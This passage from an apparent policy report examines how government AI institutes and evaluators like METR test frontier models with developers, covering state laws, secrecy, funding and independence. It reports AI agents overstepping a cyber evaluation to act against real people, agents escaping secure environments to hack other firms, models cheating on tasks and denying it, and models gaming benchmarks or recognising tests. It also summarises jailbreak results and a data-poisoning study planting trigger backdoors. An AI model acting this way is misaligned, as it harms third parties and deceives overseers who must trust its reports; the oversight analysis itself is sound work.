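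An inspector could make this comparison by drawing a random sample of approvals, counting the agency's contacts with each company, and checking whether the drugs with the most contacts later failed more often. Drugs that are harder to evaluate probably need more meetings, so the inspector would have to compare drugs of similar difficulty. The inspector would also need records of these contacts, which the FDA did not keep for Aduhelm.

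## Joint testing and research by government AI institutes and developers

UK AISI and CAISI test and study AI models with the companies that build them, but neither regulates those companies. No official inquiry appears to have examined either institute's files the way Congress examined the FDA's, so outsiders have to rely on announcements, a few published studies and news reports, most of them from 2026.

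### The rules that already bind developers

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, already have some legal duties. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| State law | Applies from | Main duties for large developers |
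|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus independent audits every year from 2028 |

These laws require developers to describe their safety measures and report serious incidents, but none sets a test that a model must pass before release. Their effect will depend largely on how officials apply them. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices to affect AI governance well beyond the state.

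Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce this a year later. Neither Britain nor the US federal government has a comparable law. Three substantial bills are before Congress, and none would override stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

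For UK AISI and CAISI, "before rules exist" has the fairly narrow meaning that no national law in the UK or the US specifies how a developer must test a model or what result is good enough. In the persuasion model, that missing standard is the approval threshold.

### The agreements and their public terms

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements gave the institute access to major new models before and after release and set up joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that they did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier developer.

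The May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI dealt with part of the second problem. NIST said CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. CAISI does not appear to have published the text of any version, so outsiders cannot see what changed.

UK AISI's access to models is voluntary too. The British government signed broader memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 and published them, but they are statements of intent with no legal force. They contain little detail about how the institute tests models. The table shows how much CAISI has disclosed about its own arrangements.

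| Question | Public answer |
|---|---|
| When does CAISI get a model? | Before release, and again afterwards |
| In what condition? | Often with safeguards reduced or removed |
| Where can it test? | In classified facilities, among other places |
| Who takes part? | Evaluators from across government, who give feedback through a task force called TRAINS |
| Who chooses the tests? | Not announced |
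| Who decides what to publish? | Not announced |
| What if a model looks too dangerous to release? | Not announced; the agreements support "voluntary product improvements" |

The unanswered questions matter most for independence, because outsiders cannot tell whether the agreement lets a developer veto publication or leaves CAISI free to publish what it likes.

### Testing models without their safeguards

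A released model will normally refuse to help with a cyberattack. A refusal shows that the safeguard worked on that occasion, but not what the model could do for someone who got past it. An evaluator who also has a version that does not refuse can measure the dangerous ability directly, then test how hard the ordinary version's safeguards are to defeat. An academic with a normal customer account can test only the safeguards. Access to the version that does not refuse is probably the main technical advantage of a voluntary agreement over independent testing.

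Testing also creates risks. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that staff had given the agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have. The institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, restricted internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. By 1 October it was able to resume most of its evaluation work.

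UK AISI deserves credit for publishing its own embarrassing mistake, but an institute that does this may still be cautious about criticizing the developers whose models it needs access to.

### Flaws that institutes found and developers fixed

Two accounts from September 2025 give the best public evidence that testing agreements improve products. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf. An attacker could have used the flaws to take control of systems the agent could access. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. UK AISI also sent the company more than a dozen reports about weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse.

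Anthropic published a similar account at the same time, *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The institutes had found several ways past the filters that block dangerous requests, and one of these methods led Anthropic to restructure part of its defences.

These repairs required no new rule, and customers benefited even if they had never heard of either institute. However, both accounts come from the developers, who have good reason to describe a flaw only after fixing it, since attackers could exploit an open one. If testers find 30 flaws, developers fix ten, and only the repaired flaws become public, outsiders will read about ten flaws, all fixed, and could easily conclude that developers fix everything.

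### Published evaluations

The most detailed joint results date from late 2024, when the American and British institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. They compared each model with earlier ones on tasks in biology, cybersecurity and software development. On one set of American cyber tasks, o1 solved 45%, compared with 35% for the best earlier model. The American testers got past Claude's built-in safeguards in most cases using publicly known tricks.

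The institutes explained their methods in enough detail for other specialists to criticise, and warned that the findings were preliminary. They set no pass mark and did not say whether either model was safe to release. Both reports appeared after the models were on sale, so outsiders could not have used them to argue for delaying the release.

Public reports cover only a small part of the 40 or more evaluations that CAISI had completed by May 2026. The rest could make developers look better or worse. National security is a reasonable ground for withholding a test that shows how to carry out an attack, but it doesn't explain withholding a short summary of how many serious weaknesses an institute found and how many remained.

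The theory predicted that an institute that depends on developers' consent would publish fewer damaging findings about them. CAISI's record provides some support for this. Its harshest well-known report, in September 2025, was about DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models anyone can download. CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI did not need DeepSeek's permission, and the White House wanted American AI to look better than its Chinese rivals. The figures may still be accurate, and other researchers could check them.

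In July 2026, UK AISI published a test of five frontier models on cyber tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. Publishing this result suggests that fear of losing access to models does not stop the institute from reporting unfavourable findings. The evidence is limited, though, because a finding that applies to every model tested does less harm to any one developer than a finding that singles it out.

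Neither institute's publications show how much its work has made AI safer. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents got out of supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into other companies. Both developers had been working with the American institute for almost two years. But the incidents happened during internal work, and a test just before public release comes too late to catch that kind of failure. The agreements may have prevented other incidents, which would leave no public record.

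### The data-poisoning study

One joint study is fully public and does not depend on anyone's product. Researchers from UK AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, studied how much bad text it takes to corrupt a language model. They published the results in October 2025 as *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues).

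Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web, where anyone can post. An attacker could plant text that teaches a model to misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears. Researchers had generally assumed that the attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training text. If so, larger models would be harder to poison, because they learn from more text.

The experiment had four steps:

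1. The researchers prepared poisoned documents. Each began with a passage of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then a stretch of random gibberish.
2. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. For each parameter, a model read about 20 tokens, or fragments of words. The smallest model therefore read about 12 billion tokens and the largest 260 billion.
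3. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text, and repeated every combination three times. This made 72 models in all.
4. They gave each finished model 300 clean passages, with and without the trigger. The attack counted as a success if the model produced gibberish after the trigger but wrote normally without it.

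The attack was unreliable with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250. Its success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training text. For the largest model, 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the training tokens. If the attack had needed the same percentage as in the smallest model, it would have taken about 5,400 documents.

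This is useful to know before writing a rule. An official unaware of the study might reasonably propose limiting text from unchecked sources to, say, 0.01% of a model's training text. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that limit would allow about 60 times as much poisoned text as the attack needed.

The study has clear limits. Producing gibberish is a nuisance but not very dangerous, and the researchers chose it partly because it is easy to measure. In smaller experiments, they poisoned the fine-tuning data of existing models and found a similar pattern for a trigger that made a model comply with harmful requests. They did not show that 250 documents would be enough to plant such behaviour during pretraining, or to poison a frontier model much larger than 13 billion parameters. Further training on clean text also weakened some of the attacks, and developers train their models much more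 before release. The researchers also added the poisoned documents to the training data themselves, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's filters.

The study is about the best public example of joint research. Its method is public, other laboratories can repeat it on small models, and the result corrected an assumption that regulators could easily have adopted. But it was also an easy study for a developer to publish, because the weakness affects the whole industry and Anthropic's commercial models were not being tested. It is therefore little evidence of whether Anthropic would publish an equally clear study of a dangerous flaw in Claude.

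### Research agreements and shared funding

In December 2025, UK AISI and Google DeepMind agreed to do research together as well as testing. The research covers how to monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of harmful intent, how a model can affect people's wellbeing even when it follows instructions correctly, and how AI might change work and the economy. Google DeepMind promised access to its models, data and ideas, and the two plan to publish joint reports.

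The research topics are broad enough to matter to many developers, which makes the work less likely to favour Google DeepMind's products. The announcement doesn't say what happens if the partners disagree about a result. The joint briefing document on aducanumab shows why that matters, since the FDA wrote it with Biogen before its own staff had agreed about the drug.

UK AISI also runs the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers who study how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. It began in July 2025 with £15 million. Its backers included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, British public research bodies, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, and Amazon Web Services, which supplies computing power. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, when the total reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

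A pooled fund is safer than direct grants from a developer, because the public institute selects the recipients and no single company is responsible for a researcher's grant. OpenAI has said its contribution does not affect who gets a grant. Even so, research funding was one of the channels of influence that experts named most often in interviews by Wei and colleagues. Some of the people best qualified to criticise a joint study by UK AISI and OpenAI may have salaries partly funded by both. The institute could reduce this problem with fairly little effort by publishing who reviewed each application and what ties they had to the donors.

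### Executive Order 14409 and classified benchmarks

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that gave other parts of the government a larger role in testing. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The Commerce Department, which contains CAISI, has only a consulting role in designing the process.

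The order also called for a voluntary framework with three parts:

- A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is a covered one.
- The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, receive the model.
- The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval. Its stated reasons are that heavy regulation would stifle innovation, while advanced AI creates security risks that need a coordinated response. The Congressional Research Service says the order could help find weaknesses earlier, but could leave gaps if major developers stay out or if 30 days is too short. It adds that attackers could target a government store of sensitive model details.

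There is a good argument for keeping the benchmark secret. A developer that knew the exact tasks could train its model to do badly on them, and in the persuasion model a firm gains by designing its test around a threshold it knows. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from knowing whether the threshold has moved, for example if the NSA became more lenient after months of working with developers.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch its mistakes. It also objects that there are no published criteria for trusted partners. The second objection resembles the complaint about sandboxes, since trusted partners get to use the most advanced models before their competitors do.

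### The August framework

The government finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August but did not publish it. Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reported that officials would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

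On 4 August, representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, went to the White House to review the US framework for regulating AI models. 高 (2026) reports in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that officials gave the details only to attendees. The framework applies only to closed models, which users cannot download. Participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting, so the text may not have been final.

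A coalition of groups from the left and right called for the framework to be published. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that open-source developers had mostly missed the preview. Daedalean's competitors were similarly disadvantaged while they waited for its second report, but they knew what EASA's consultation draft said. A small AI developer could not prepare for the government's review because it had not seen the terms. The argument for keeping a benchmark secret does not apply to these terms, because publishing a timetable or a confidentiality rule would not help anyone cheat.

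The arrangement may also not be fully voluntary. In mid-June, an export-control order from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to take two of its best models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline. Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, some of whom officials approved individually. Five Democratic senators wrote to ask the White House what standards it was using. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security. Hashim and colleagues go further and describe the administration's approach as licensing in effect.

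This changes the theory's account of why a developer would join. Developers may want free expertise and a good reputation, but they may also fear being ordered to withdraw a product. That fear gives the government more influence over the tests than it would have in a purely voluntary scheme, which may be good for safety. But it also gives a company less reason to volunteer unfavorable findings about its own model. Biogen and Boeing similarly had more to lose from such findings than Daedalean did.

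The administration has since turned to private auditors as well. In September six developers signed commitments that included independent audits. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the commitments as a continuation of self-regulation. The companies must hire the auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The Straits Times reported that on 9 October a White House task force also required developers to report security incidents. Congress has passed no frontier AI law that would penalise developers for failing to meet either demand.

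### CAISI's silence and its move towards the White House

Sometime before August 2026, CAISI stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. Members of Congress asked why, but an Associated Press story of 8 November, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), still reported no official explanation. The White House did not answer the reporter's specific questions about the centre.

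The centre was weak by then. The government hired a director in April and dismissed him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has run the centre since. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. An institute this small could struggle to test every important model properly, even without interference.

The centre's officials were also asked to report informally to a White House office. In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), where they would report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. A White House official explained that coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor and that the centre's leaders needed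 to be closer to where the government makes decisions about AI. Some outsiders thought the change could also bring the centre more money and attention.

Critics fear that officials could soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. That would be indirect capture, with companies influencing the White House and the White House influencing the testers. Nobody has publicly produced a report that officials altered. The reports may instead have stopped for ordinary reasons, such as staff departures or a shift to classified work.

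Both sides could be right, because an institute can gain influence inside government while losing credibility outside it. The new arrangement would be much easier to defend if the centre were still publishing. Outsiders now cannot tell whether it has found nothing worrying, found something and told only the developer, or found something that an official preferred to keep quiet.

### The dispute over testing in Britain

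For a while in September 2026, the American government also limited UK AISI's access to new models. The Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share them with the institute until American officials had tested them. *White House tells AI giants to hold models back* (Koopman, 2026) cites a senior official as saying that Washington wanted to make sure the systems were secure before sharing them with allies, and that this had been its policy with every new frontier model.

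Anthropic did not give UK AISI its new Claude Mythos 5.1 model. The company said that access was initially limited to American organisations and that it was working with the government to widen access. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute had not received the model but said that its relations with all frontier developers remained strong. The institute was able to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

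A model that is very good at hacking is dangerous to share, because each extra institute that holds a copy is another place from which someone could steal it. But when two governments test the same model, each can catch what the other has missed. A second test is most useful before release, and it matters more when one of the institutes has stopped publishing.

The US government reportedly dropped the request in October. The episode lasted only a few weeks, but it showed that UK AISI depends on a foreign government as well as on the companies. The institute's staff had to wait because British law gives them no power to demand a model.

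### Spain's pilot sandbox and the EU timetable

In November 2023, before the EU had adopted the AI Act, the Spanish government issued a decree setting up a sandbox in which it and companies could try out the Act's coming requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or medical diagnosis. The decree was public, so any company could read the terms before applying.

In April 2025 the government chose 12 systems in fields including biometrics, employment, essential services, critical infrastructure, machinery and medical diagnostics. Companies worked through the requirements with advice from officials and outside experts. The companies received no exemption from existing law, so Allen's main objection to financial sandboxes does not apply.

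In December 2025 the Spanish AI supervisory agency, AESIA, published 16 guides based partly on this work. Two introduce the Act, 13 cover individual duties such as risk management, data quality and human oversight, and the last explains a set of checklists. The guides are not binding, and any company can use them for free. This includes competitors of the 12 participants, so taking part gave less of an advantage than if the lessons had stayed private.

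Spain's task was easier than UK AISI's. When the tests began, the Act already specified what companies had to achieve, but not how. The systems were also ordinary products whose details were unlikely to help anyone build a weapon. Still, the comparison suggests that much of the secrecy around frontier testing is a choice, because a government can publish the terms of the collaboration, the selection process and the general lessons without revealing a dangerous test result. The Spanish guides give general advice but do not report how the 12 systems performed, so readers can't check which recommendations came from the tests and which the agency would have written anyway.

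The AI Act originally required every member state to have at least one sandbox by 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone the deadline to 2 August 2027, in a package that also delayed the rules for most high-risk systems until 2 December 2027. A country that opens its sandbox on the day of the deadline will have four months to learn from it before those rules apply. Technical experts thought that even the five months of testing in the AI Airlock's second round were too short.

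## How an AI institute could structure joint research

CAISI has published few of its terms with developers, and UK AISI's memoranda contain little detail. The most useful precedents come from METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of frontier models, because it often states in its reports what the developer could delete from them. METR is not a government body, but it is a partner of UK AISI and also depends on developers' consent.

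### The question and the test

A developer that chooses the test can steer the result, as the persuasion model explains, but it can also pick a poor measure in good faith. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of AI that speeds up AI research, which drew on a survey about how people used Anthropic's models. METR thought that the survey gave little evidence of the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and framing, and that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion.

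An institute that designs a test alone may miss weaknesses that the developer's engineers already know about. It could let developers comment on the plan and propose failures to study, but make the final choice itself. Some developers will refuse to take part on those terms, and the institute will have to accept that.

The choice of research question matters as much as the choice of test. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that it is too early to talk of "auditing" and "verifying", because nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. A model may score well on an alignment benchmark only because training taught it to game the benchmark. This favours joint studies of how to measure a risk over studies that declare a model safe. The drawback is that studies of measurement won't tell a worried minister whether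 next month's release is safe.

Before the work starts, the institute should publish a short note on what evidence would persuade it. EASA wrote no such note before it met Daedalean's engineers. The note takes a few days to write. It may turn out to be naive, so the institute needs to be able to revise it, giving the date and reason for each change.

### One developer or several

Working with one developer is quicker and allows more depth, but the method may become too closely suited to that developer's product. Working with several lets the institute make comparisons, but it also involves several legal teams, and the project will move only as fast as the slowest one.

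In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a METR pilot on the risk that AI agents could deliberately cause harm inside the companies that build them. METR tested internal models, read their written reasoning and gave each company a private report. The pilot shows that four rivals will join the same study, but according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the evaluators tried not to invite prominent comparisons between the companies, which lost some of the benefit of including all four.

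Three developers is probably a reasonable number for a first study. Competition law limits what rivals can tell each other, so the institute should collect each company's data separately and share only the method. It can also include in the study a model that anyone can download, which requires nobody's consent and lets outsiders repeat part of the work.

### Access to models, data and staff

An institute can test a finished model through an ordinary account, test a version with its safeguards removed, or put its own staff inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for the last option because tests of the finished model come too late to prevent harm during internal use, they reveal little about the company's monitoring, and the model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion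 because it hopes to provide embedded evaluators, but the first two points are hard to dispute.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, responded that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Gyges (2026) had already argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke their access. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. These are close to the conditions Kwak associates with cultural capture.

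Wider access also gives attackers another target. METR (2026) reported two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key to public models and ran up a large bill, and in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. For the most sensitive projects, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they refer to it by a codename.

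Access should therefore depend on the research question. Researchers studying safeguards need the model with and without them, and records of what the filters blocked, but not the company's plans for its next training run. Testing on the developer's computers avoids making another copy of the model, but lets the developer watch the test unless the contract forbids it and the institute can check that the developer complies.

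### Who pays

Hourly fees suit EASA, which has no European rival, but AI developers have more choice of evaluator. An institute that depended on their fees could lose work to a more lenient competitor.

An evaluator funded by donations can avoid charging developers fees but still depend on them in other ways. METR is funded by donations and accepts free access and computing credits from companies whose models it assesses. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. By that standard, free credits are a problem if the evaluator could not work without them.

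Private money could soon far exceed public budgets. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years. That averages at least $200 million a year each, 20 times CAISI's budget. Anthropic admits that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

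Paying salaries with public money is the cleanest option, though it leaves the institute dependent on politicians. Accepting free computing is a tolerable exception if the institute publishes how much the computing is worth. A compulsory levy on all large developers would be better still, but only a legislature can impose one.

### Ownership, publication and secrecy

To avoid a delay like the one over Daedalean's second report, an institute should own the method and the text, while each developer keeps its model and data.

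The right to publish is harder to negotiate. When METR reviewed what Anthropic had written about misaligned models, Anthropic could veto the whole review or delete any part of it. It deleted nothing, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the October agreement removed the veto. Anthropic could still delete confidential details, and it used that right extensively in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

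| METR's work | What developers could do | What the public got |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot with four developers | Approve or refuse the use of non-public evidence | Shared findings, few comparisons |
| Review on misalignment | Veto or delete anything | The full review, with minor edits |
| Assessment of AI research at Anthropic | Delete non-public information | The main conclusions, but not most of the best evidence |

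The review on misalignment was published most fully even though it had the strictest terms, probably because it relied only on a report Anthropic had already written, while the later assessment used far more internal information. Evaluators can publish a smaller share of their evidence when they see more confidential information.

METR could disclose that Anthropic had deleted material and whether its own findings depended on that material. This right is valuable because readers know what they are taking on trust. They still cannot check the conclusion, which is Cotra's main worry about basing safety standards on private judgement.

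METR's record also counts against the prediction that evaluators who need consent will keep quiet. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. However, METR says its need for good relations with companies influenced the four-developer pilot. It contested few deletions and left out some unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor important to its main assessment. A careful author might have cut those claims anyway, but outsiders cannot judge whether the cuts were justified.

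A third party can settle some disputes over deletions. METR (2025) reviewed the deletions in an Anthropic report on sabotage by AI models. It read the full and public versions and found that, on balance, the company's stated reasons justified the deletions. An institute could appoint someone to do the same for its own reports.

The institute should also set different time limits for different secrets. Security researchers often give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, which is a sensible default for ordinary attacks. Instructions that would help someone make a biological weapon should stay secret indefinitely. For commercial data, one year would be better than the five that American CRADAs allow, with any extension explained in public. Shorter limits will make some developers share less.

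### Later decisions, secondments and jobs

The people who know most about a joint study may be the least able to judge it independently, as the aducanumab case suggests. But keeping them out of rulemaking entirely would waste the expertise the study produced. The institute's researchers should brief the officials who write rules and answer their questions, but someone else should write the recommendation. A small institute may have to borrow that person from another agency or a foreign counterpart.

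Secondments are a cheap way to acquire expertise. US law on staff exchanges lets agencies borrow people from universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centres, but not from ordinary companies. A company's engineers can still work alongside officials under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). They should explain their system and help run it, but not grade its answers or see a rival's unpublished results.

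American law also bars officials from working on a matter that affects the finances of a company they are negotiating a job with. After leaving government, they may not represent a company in dealings over a specific contract they worked on. But a general rule usually counts as a separate matter, so a junior researcher could finish a joint study, join the developer and lobby on the rule that follows.

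A waiting period written into employment contracts could close this gap, but a long one would deter the people an institute most needs. Six months on full pay seems a fair compromise for those who lead a study. Other staff may only need to disclose job offers from participating developers and come off the project.

### A seat for outsiders

An institute can invite outsiders to comment on the finished report, let them observe the work, or give them some power over it. Comments on a finished report are easy to collect but come too late to change the test. Full tripartism, which would give an outside group both power over the work and access to the institute's information, is difficult when that information includes working attacks.

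A more practical version would let a small panel add a question to the test plan, attach its own opinion to the report, and choose the person who rules on deletions. The institute should pay the panel's members, because unpaid panels are often made up of people whose employers can afford to lend them. The panel should also include a smaller developer, which will notice if the method requires a large company's staff.

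This takes time and increases the risk of leaks. In the United States, a panel that gives an agency collective advice must usually meet in public and have balanced membership, although the law makes exceptions for secret material.

### An end date and a route into rules

A fixed end date stops a joint study from turning into a permanent relationship that neither side wants to upset. The institute may need to extend a study once, and if it does, it should publicly explain why.

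Getting anybody to use the results is harder. EASA controls most of the steps on its own readiness scale, but an AI institute that publishes guidance or proposes a standard has to persuade somebody else to make it binding. Pre-Cert is a warning, because the FDA lacked the legal authority for it. Before the study starts, the institute should therefore find a government department or standards body that promises to reply to the results by a certain date. If none will, the institute should consider studying something else.

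### What does not transfer from aviation and finance

Aviation engineers can estimate a failure rate from a sample because runway glare does not change in response to their tests. But attackers who learn that a filter blocks one kind of request try another, so a filter may fail against a new attack no matter how many old ones it has stopped.

Most of the methods used to study financial sandboxes cannot be used on frontier developers because there are so few of them. Researchers have no useful control group, replacing a company's name with a letter gives it little protection, and one refusal can ruin a study.

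EASA's pace would not work either. Its first guidance appeared 21 months after the landing study ended, and an AI developer may replace its model several times in that period. An institute is therefore better off studying methods that will still apply after a model is replaced, and repeating the measurements on each new model.

When one firm gets privileged access to a regulator, the usual remedy is to publish the research. A full account of how someone broke a safeguard also helps attackers, but the institute can still publish the failure rates, the scoring rules and the terms of the contract.

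Finally, an institute cannot give developers permission to operate, as a financial sandbox can. The FCA could give a start-up a restricted licence, and EASA will one day decide whether Daedalean's product may fly. An institute without such powers has less to offer developers in return for their cooperation, but it also has less reason to hurry a study towards approval.

### Current proposals and their critics

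The Federation of American Scientists wants outside experts to check the classified benchmark that Executive Order 14409 created. The Defense Department would choose them from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which private organisations run for the government. The centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers' money, and they already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they approve cloud services. NIST would publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access to models, based on what each organisation does.

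The Federation admits that another assessor would take time and money, but thinks both are manageable. However, the centres already work for the agencies whose judgement they would check, and the Federation does not resolve this weakness. The centres would be independent of developers but not of the government, and CAISI's silence suggests that both kinds of independence matter. The published criteria do not have this weakness and would cost very little.

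In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the general pace of development. The government could block the training or release of a model, and a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next. The main change for joint research is that access would no longer depend on a developer's goodwill. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Bank supervisors have legal powers, so the comparison is poor while access is voluntary, but a law could make it a good one.

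In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) report that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture". He argued that large labs can absorb its fixed costs, while companies that make many small custom models cannot. VandeHei and Allen reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download them and remove their safeguards.

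Critics elsewhere on the political spectrum share some of his suspicion. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, writes in a conservative paper that big business does not need to capture rules it created. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants regulation but does not want to leave its design to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself and points out that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's call got a chilly reception outside Anthropic, though leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft also called for limits or regulation at about the same time.

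Anthropic could gain from the plan, but that does not prove capture, for the reason Carpenter and Moss gave against Stigler. The critics are still right to look for an advantage. Anthropic already has embedded evaluators, so a law requiring them would cost it less than it would cost a rival without them. Sacks's point about fixed costs is the easiest to address, because a legislature can apply the duties only to large developers, as three American states have done. It is harder to stop the leading companies from defining good evaluation as whatever they already do, and joint research would make that problem worse if only those companies took part.

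American sandbox bills start from the opposite concern, that existing rules obstruct AI. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would let companies apply for two-year waivers of federal rules, renewable for up to ten years in total. Another bill would have financial regulators set up AI labs where firms could propose a different way to comply. Waivers may help a bank that wants to use AI, but they add little to research on frontier models, where the problem is the lack of a federal rule that defines a safe model. Allen's objection also applies, since agencies can often learn what they need without suspending anyone's protection.

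Private assessors are another option. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed that governments set the goals and license private regulators, which developers would have to hire. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the developers' voluntary White House commitments of September 2026 cover audits, internal controls and board oversight. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, raises the good question of who will audit the auditors, though she runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter accreditation.

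Licensed assessors could expand faster than a public institute and pay better salaries. But if developers choose and pay them, the lenient ones may win more work. Before the 2008 financial crisis, issuers of mortgage securities paid credit-rating agencies, which gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. An institute could reduce this risk by assigning assessors to developers and occasionally giving assessors a model with a planted flaw to see whether they find it. Neither safeguard works until assessors have a sound method to follow, and joint research could help provide one.

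### Illustration: a nine-month study of misuse safeguards

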